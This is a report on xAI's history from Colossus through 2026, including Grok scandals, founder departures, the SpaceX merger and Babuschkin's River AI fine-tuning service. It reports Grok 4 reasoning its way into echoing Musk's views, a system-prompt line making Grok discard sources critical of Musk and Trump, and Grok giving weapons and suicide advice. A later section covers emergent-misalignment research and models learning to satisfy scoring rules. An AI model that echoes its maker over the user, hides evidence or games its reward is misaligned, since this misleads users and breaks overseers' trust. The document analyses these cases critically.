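Babuschkin was at xAI throughout the construction. In his farewell post, quoted by Verdict, he wrote that he had created "many of the foundational tools" for launching and managing training jobs. He later oversaw engineering across infrastructure, product and applied AI. His early work must have overlapped with Kosic's, but no published account divides the credit between them.

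He also counted Colossus among his achievements and said it took 120 days to build. A cluster with so many chips is hard to network as well as to assemble. During training, each chip works on its own share of the job but must constantly exchange results with the others, so a congested network leaves expensive hardware idle. NVIDIA said its networking equipment kept data throughput at 95% in Colossus, against 60% for standard Ethernet at that scale. Those are the seller's own figures, but they give an idea of how much computing a poor network can waste.

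xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips, in 92 days by its own count. The Memphis chamber's dates match this exactly, with 100,000 chips on 3 September and 200,000 on 4 December. Yet the timeline on xAI's page puts the doubling in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking, whereas 122 and 92 days add up to only 214. Perhaps work on the expansion started late, or the extra chips were in place some time before they were all in use. The build was extraordinarily fast on either count.

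xAI released four generations of Grok while Babuschkin was there. The first came out in late 2023. Grok-2 followed in August 2024, and xAI trained it on about 15,000 H100s, according to Hetzner. Colossus was for Grok 3, which Musk had hoped to release by December 2024 and which appeared in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder whom Musk had once hired away to Tesla, tried it and put its reasoning at about the level of OpenAI's strongest models. He called the speed of xAI's progress "unprecedented", since the team had started from scratch about a year before, as Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

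That result fits what Babuschkin argued at xAI's launch in 2023, that a small team with a lot of computing power per researcher would do well. But xAI could also learn from what its competitors had already worked out, which may explain part of the result. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a month before Babuschkin left.

### The system prompt of February 2025

Within days of Grok 3's release, users posted screenshots in which it said that both Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said that xAI had patched it. Grok also told some users that Musk "spreads lies".

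Around then an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction did not change the model itself, but it made Grok discard the evidence on one side of a question before answering. Users who asked about the subject could not tell this from the answer alone.

They could tell from the prompt, however, because xAI let users read its system prompts. Several people found the line and posted it on X, Musk's social network, where Babuschkin confirmed that it was genuine. He wrote that an employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also wrote that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. In a separate post, he said the employee had come from OpenAI and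 hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

It was odd for him to stress this, since he and Kosic had both come from OpenAI. Musk was suing OpenAI again by then, so it seems an unlikely place to learn to protect his reputation. Eagerness to please a new employer would explain the change at least as well, though the employee's own account never became public.

The more serious admission was that one person could change a public product's instructions without anyone else's approval. Software companies commonly require a second engineer to review a change before it goes live. Either xAI had no such rule for its prompts or the employee got around it. Babuschkin ran engineering, so he or someone who reported to him was presumably responsible for preventing this.

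He took a more cheerful view. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that "the system is working as it should" and that he was glad xAI left its prompts public. He was right about the openness, because the line might have stayed in a secret prompt for much longer. But the change was caught only after it had reached users, and only because strangers happened to be reading the prompt. The episode was also awkward for xAI because its founder had argued, using the example of HAL 9000, that developers must not make an AI conceal things.

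### Grok's failures in May and July, and the critics

Grok malfunctioned again in May 2025, when it "seemingly became obsessed" with the idea of a white genocide in South Africa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company* (2025). In July it produced the antisemitic posts already mentioned, in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised "for the horrific behavior many experienced".

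Grok 4, released that same month, then showed similar problems, and xAI explained their causes in more detail. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes the company's explanation. Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme about itself. When they asked what it thought about something, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic to agree with the company. xAI changed the prompts and published the details on GitHub.

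By this account, nobody had told Grok to follow Musk. In February the bias was visible in the prompt, but in July the model arrived at it by reasoning about who had made Grok, which could not have been predicted from the prompt alone. A developer has to test the model to find such behaviour, and researchers elsewhere were asking whether xAI had tested Grok 4 properly.

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report that leading laboratories usually publish on a new model's capabilities, dangers and testing. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether the model had received any safety training. He also objected to its companion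 mode, which he thought amplified the emotional dependence that chatbots can already cause. Al-Sibai quotes both men at length in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

Both worked for competitors, and Barak said he had hesitated to post for that reason. Marks acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had "issues" too, since both had released models before the accompanying cards, but said they at least tested their models and documented the findings. xAI had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising, among other things, to disclose what its models can do and to be open about how it assesses their risks.

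Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, though, and xAI's press office did not answer Nolan's questions. Hendrycks did not dispute the critics' complaint that outsiders could not judge the tests, and the critics were right about that. xAI's card for Grok 4 and its finished *Risk Management Framework* are both dated 20 August, six weeks after the release and a week after Babuschkin left.

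The rest of the industry was also doing poorly on safety. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) graded the leading AI companies and found a "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety", especially to addressing the risk of losing control of AI. Babuschkin mentions the institute's founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, in his account of why he left xAI.

### Babuschkin's departure

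Babuschkin announced on X on 13 August 2025 that it was his last day at xAI. He wanted to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity". He traced the decision to a dinner with Tegmark, who showed him a photograph of his young sons and asked how people could build AI so that children like them would flourish. Babuschkin wrote that the question affected him deeply. Tegmark, like Musk, had called for a pause in AI training in 2023.

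In the post, which contains no criticism of xAI, Babuschkin recalled that he and Musk talked for hours when they first met and agreed that the world needed "a new AI company with a different kind of mission". He noted that Musk had warned of the dangers of powerful AI for years. He credited the speed of the Memphis build to hard work and team spirit, and ended with "The singularity is near, but humanity's future is bright!" (The singularity is the point at which AI starts to improve faster than people can follow.) Musk thanked him and replied, "We wouldn't be here without you."

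Reporters saw the timing of Babuschkin's exit as significant. The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift* acknowledges that he did not link his exit to Grok's scandals, but suggests that "internal tensions and ethical concerns may have played a role". It cites the bad publicity of the preceding months, including over a new feature that let users make nude videos of public figures. Verdict notes that Robert Keele, xAI's head of legal affairs, and Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, had also left recently. SiliconANGLE adds that Yaccarino did not mention scandals when she left.

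It is reasonable to suspect that Babuschkin was unhappy with xAI's safety practice, although none of these reports quotes him or anyone who worked with him as saying so. He left to work on safety a month after researchers had attacked the company over it, and people who leave a company they helped to start seldom criticise it on their last day. But his own explanation fits the facts equally well. He could have decided that safety research needed more money without thinking that xAI neglected it, and he had publicly defended the company's procedures in February. He didn't say why he could not do this work at xAI.

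Babuschkin then started an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures. He promised that it would support AI safety research and back start-ups that develop "AI and agentic systems that advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe". Agentic systems carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. The aim of unlocking the universe's mysteries was much the same as the mission Musk had given xAI.

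## River AI, Project Prometheus and the end of xAI's founding team in 2026

Babuschkin was the third of Musk's eleven co-founders to leave xAI, after Kosic in April 2024 and Christian Szegedy in February 2025. The other eight left in the first three months of 2026, while SpaceX was acquiring xAI.

### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI with shares on 2 February. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with the deal who were cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The purchase included X, which xAI had bought in March 2025.

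Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the companies as "entities under common control", so the $250 billion price was not negotiated between independent parties. It was close to the valuation of about $230 billion at which xAI had raised money in January. But Tesla had put $2 billion into that round, and its shareholders are suing Musk over the investment, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

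Musk said the purpose of the merger was to build data centres in orbit, which he expects to be the cheapest source of computing power for AI. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reports a simpler explanation from sceptics, which is that xAI needed huge sums for chips, electricity and buildings, and SpaceX could help to pay. Both explanations may be true. In 2018 Musk had similarly wanted Tesla's business to support OpenAI.

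He also has more control over SpaceX than he ever sought at OpenAI, where his co-founders balked in 2017 at giving him four of the seven board seats. In its filing of 3 June, SpaceX planned to sell about 556 million shares to the public at an expected $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. Musk would still hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, mostly through a class of shares with ten votes each.

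### The last eight exits

Greg Yang left in January, citing his health. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his exit on Monday 9 February, according to Nolan, and Jimmy Ba followed the next day. The Next Web dates Wu's announcement to 10 February. Ba had led xAI's research and safety work. In his farewell post, he thanked Musk and promised to keep in touch as "a friend of the team".

Toby Pohlen had left by mid-March, weeks after taking over Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office worker's job. xAI reportedly paused the project when he left (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). Guodong Zhang, who ran image generation, announced his departure on 12 March, and Zihang Dai left the same week. In his farewell, quoted in Futurism's *Starting Over*, Zhang mentioned a "wild journey" and his excitement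 about the next chapter, but gave no reason for leaving.

That left Manuel Kroiss, head of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a model), and Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider called Musk's "right-hand operator". According to AI News' *Elon Musk's last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026), Business Insider reported on Wednesday 25 March that Kroiss had told people he was leaving, and later that Nordeen had left that Friday. Musk was now the only one of the twelve founders still at the company.

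Musk gave two explanations for the exits. At a staff meeting in February, he said that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones, which made the departures sound like part of a planned reorganisation. On 12 March, he wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports the post alongside Zhang's exit. Musk added that the same thing had happened at Tesla. He also apologised to talented people whom xAI had refused jobs or interviews, and said he and a colleague were reviewing the rejected applications.

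These explanations don't fit together well, since it is odd that the early stage had to be redone if the founders were good at it. Musk had run xAI throughout, so the second explanation is also a criticism of his own work. He had some grounds for it. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*, he admitted that Grok was behind its competitors at writing code and hoped to catch up by mid-2026. He hired two senior people from the coding company Cursor to help.

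The Next Web concludes that xAI's problem must have been organisational, because it had plenty of money and machines. Reported tension over demands for better models before Ba's exit gives this some support. But the same article mentions pay as another motive for leaving, since competitors were offering researchers enormous sums, reportedly up to $300 million over four years at Meta. Most of the eight left without publicly criticising xAI, and there is no basis for assuming they all left for the same reason.

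SpaceX's AI group made further cuts after the founders left. It laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for generating images and video, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. They made up most of the team, which worked in the field that Zhang had overseen.

xAI had also gone to court over staff who left for OpenAI, accusing OpenAI in September 2025 of obtaining its trade secrets through them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 and barred xAI from refiling it, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to hand over secrets about Grok, as South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

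### Kosic at Project Prometheus

Kosic also changed employers that spring, leaving OpenAI for the second time and joining Project Prometheus, a start-up led by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and former Google executive Vikram Bajaj. *xAI Co-Founder Joins Secret Jeff Bezos Project* (Jeanfrancois, 2026) reported the move on 8 April 2026.

Prometheus is developing AI that can model the physical world, for work such as designing engines. It had hired hundreds of people in San Francisco, London and Zurich by the time Kosic joined. He works on AI infrastructure there, as he did at OpenAI and xAI.

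Bezos and Bajaj also want to raise tens of billions of dollars for a permanent investment vehicle that would buy stakes in companies in fields such as aerospace and architecture, according to The Decoder. Kosic had called for more competition in AI when he joined xAI. Prometheus adds a competitor, but it also puts more AI under the direction of one of the world's richest men, and the investment plan would extend his influence to companies that might use the technology.

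### The money behind River AI

Babuschkin went back to running an AI company, River AI, which he incorporated in Nevada on 20 April 2026, eight months after leaving xAI to work on safety. By 14 May he was in talks to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion, according to several unnamed sources in Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026). They said he was also investing up to $100 million of his own money.

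River launched publicly on 10 June, and on 11 August it announced raising $1.1 billion. The venture capital firm General Catalyst led the round with AMP PBC. The chip makers NVIDIA and AMD made strategic investments, and Y Combinator and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, also took part. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD, and Axios (2026) both confirm the total and the list of investors.

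River did not disclose its valuation. If the round closed at the $5 billion mentioned in May, the new investors bought roughly a fifth of the company. Babuschkin's $100 million would have bought about 2% at that price, but his total stake is probably much larger, since founders usually hold shares from the start. The investors River named do not include his own firm, Babuschkin Ventures.

The chip makers have an interest in River's success, since thousands of companies would need chips if they trained their own models instead of renting a few large ones. General Catalyst's chief executive, Hemant Taneja, gave a patriotic reason, saying that American leadership in AI "urgently requires leadership in open weight models". Anyone may download, run and modify the parameters of an open weight model.

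### What River sells

River sells access to an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send instructions to River. The customer picks an open-weight model and trains it further on River's machines. *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two methods River offers, reinforcement learning and LoRA. Customers can use them together, because reinforcement learning determines what the model learns from and LoRA determines which numbers change.

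In reinforcement learning, the customer supplies tasks and a way of scoring answers. A company that wants a model to fix its software might give it known bugs and award a point whenever the repaired program passes its tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjusted model then repeats the process.

This is awkward to run because one set of chips usually generates the attempts while another does the training. After each adjustment, the new weights have to reach the generating chips. The software on both sets must also calculate nearly the same probability for each word the model wrote, or the training software will correct the model for things it would not have done. River handles both problems and adds or removes chips as the job requires. This is close to Babuschkin's earlier work at xAI, where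 he built tools for launching and managing training jobs.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the training cheaper. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA freezes the original matrix, *W*, and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, beside it. For an input *x*, the output becomes

*Wx* + *BAx*

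Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the add-on has 262,144, about 0.4% of the original. *A* condenses the input to 16 numbers and *B* expands those to 8,192, so the add-on can change the output in only 16 independent directions, however long training lasts.

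That limit matters less than one might expect. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a similar service called Tinker, says in its *tinker-cookbook* that it believes LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, "especially in RL" (reinforcement learning). A plausible reason is that each attempt's score carries very little information, so a small add-on can hold what the model learns. Selling Tinker gives the company a reason to promote the method, but also a reason to find out whether it works.

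River says that a complex reinforcement learning run takes 15 to 20 minutes through its API, and that customers pay between a quarter and half of what closed alternatives cost. The run time is hard to judge without knowing what River counts as complex. The price claim leaves out Tinker, a more useful comparison because it also trains open-weight models. River charges by the token, the word fragment that language models process, so customers do not pay for idle chips.

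River promises that customers will own the models they train. With LoRA, only the add-on is new and specific to the customer, and it is useless without the base model it was trained for. Anyone can download that base model, and its original licence still applies. Customers are still more independent than if they rented a closed model, which its developer can change or withdraw. A customer who holds both the add-on and the base weights can move to another supplier or run the model on its own machines.

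### Safety by serving the user

River holds that alignment and safety follow from building AI around the person it serves. When River announced its funding, Babuschkin said that an AI ought to feel as if it worked for its user and "not the lab that trained it". Musk, by contrast, has argued that a curious AI would spare people because it found them interesting.

The approach does address one real danger, that a few companies will control the AI everyone else depends on. Babuschkin had seen a small example at xAI in February 2025, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. A person who runs a model on their own machine writes its standing instructions and can delete a line like that. Biases from training are harder to remove, because the laboratory that made the base model did nearly all of its training, and a small add-on will leave many of the model's learned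 behaviors in place.

The person using an AI is also often not its owner. River sells to developers and companies, and many of them will offer their models to customers. Someone who asks an insurer's chatbot about a claim is talking to a model trained to suit the insurer. River plans hardware that would keep a personal AI physically close to the person it serves, which fits the company's safety view better than its current service does.

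An AI that is loyal to its user can still harm other people. For example, it could help a fraudster write convincing letters to his victims. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse, monitor for abuse and close the fraudster's account. River could do some of this while a model runs on its machines, but not after the customer has moved the weights elsewhere.

Further training can also undo good behaviour that the original developer trained into a model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned open-weight models on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. An add-on of rank 1, which would be 16,384 numbers for the matrix above, was enough to produce the effect. The researchers chose bad data on purpose,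 and most companies won't, but a customer who checks only whether the model has improved at its task could miss such a change.

Scott Alexander objected to xAI's plan because developers can't tell which goal a model has learned. His objection also applies to reinforcement learning at River. A model that earns a high score may have learned to help its user, or only to satisfy the scoring rule. Users who control the training still face this problem, and most of them know less about detecting it than a large laboratory does.

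Because open weights are public, criminals with the skill and the chips can already retrain them without River's help. But River advertises that its customers need no infrastructure team, a convenience that attracts honest small companies and would also help criminals who lack those resources. How much risk River adds therefore depends largely on whom it accepts as customers and what it checks before they take a model away.
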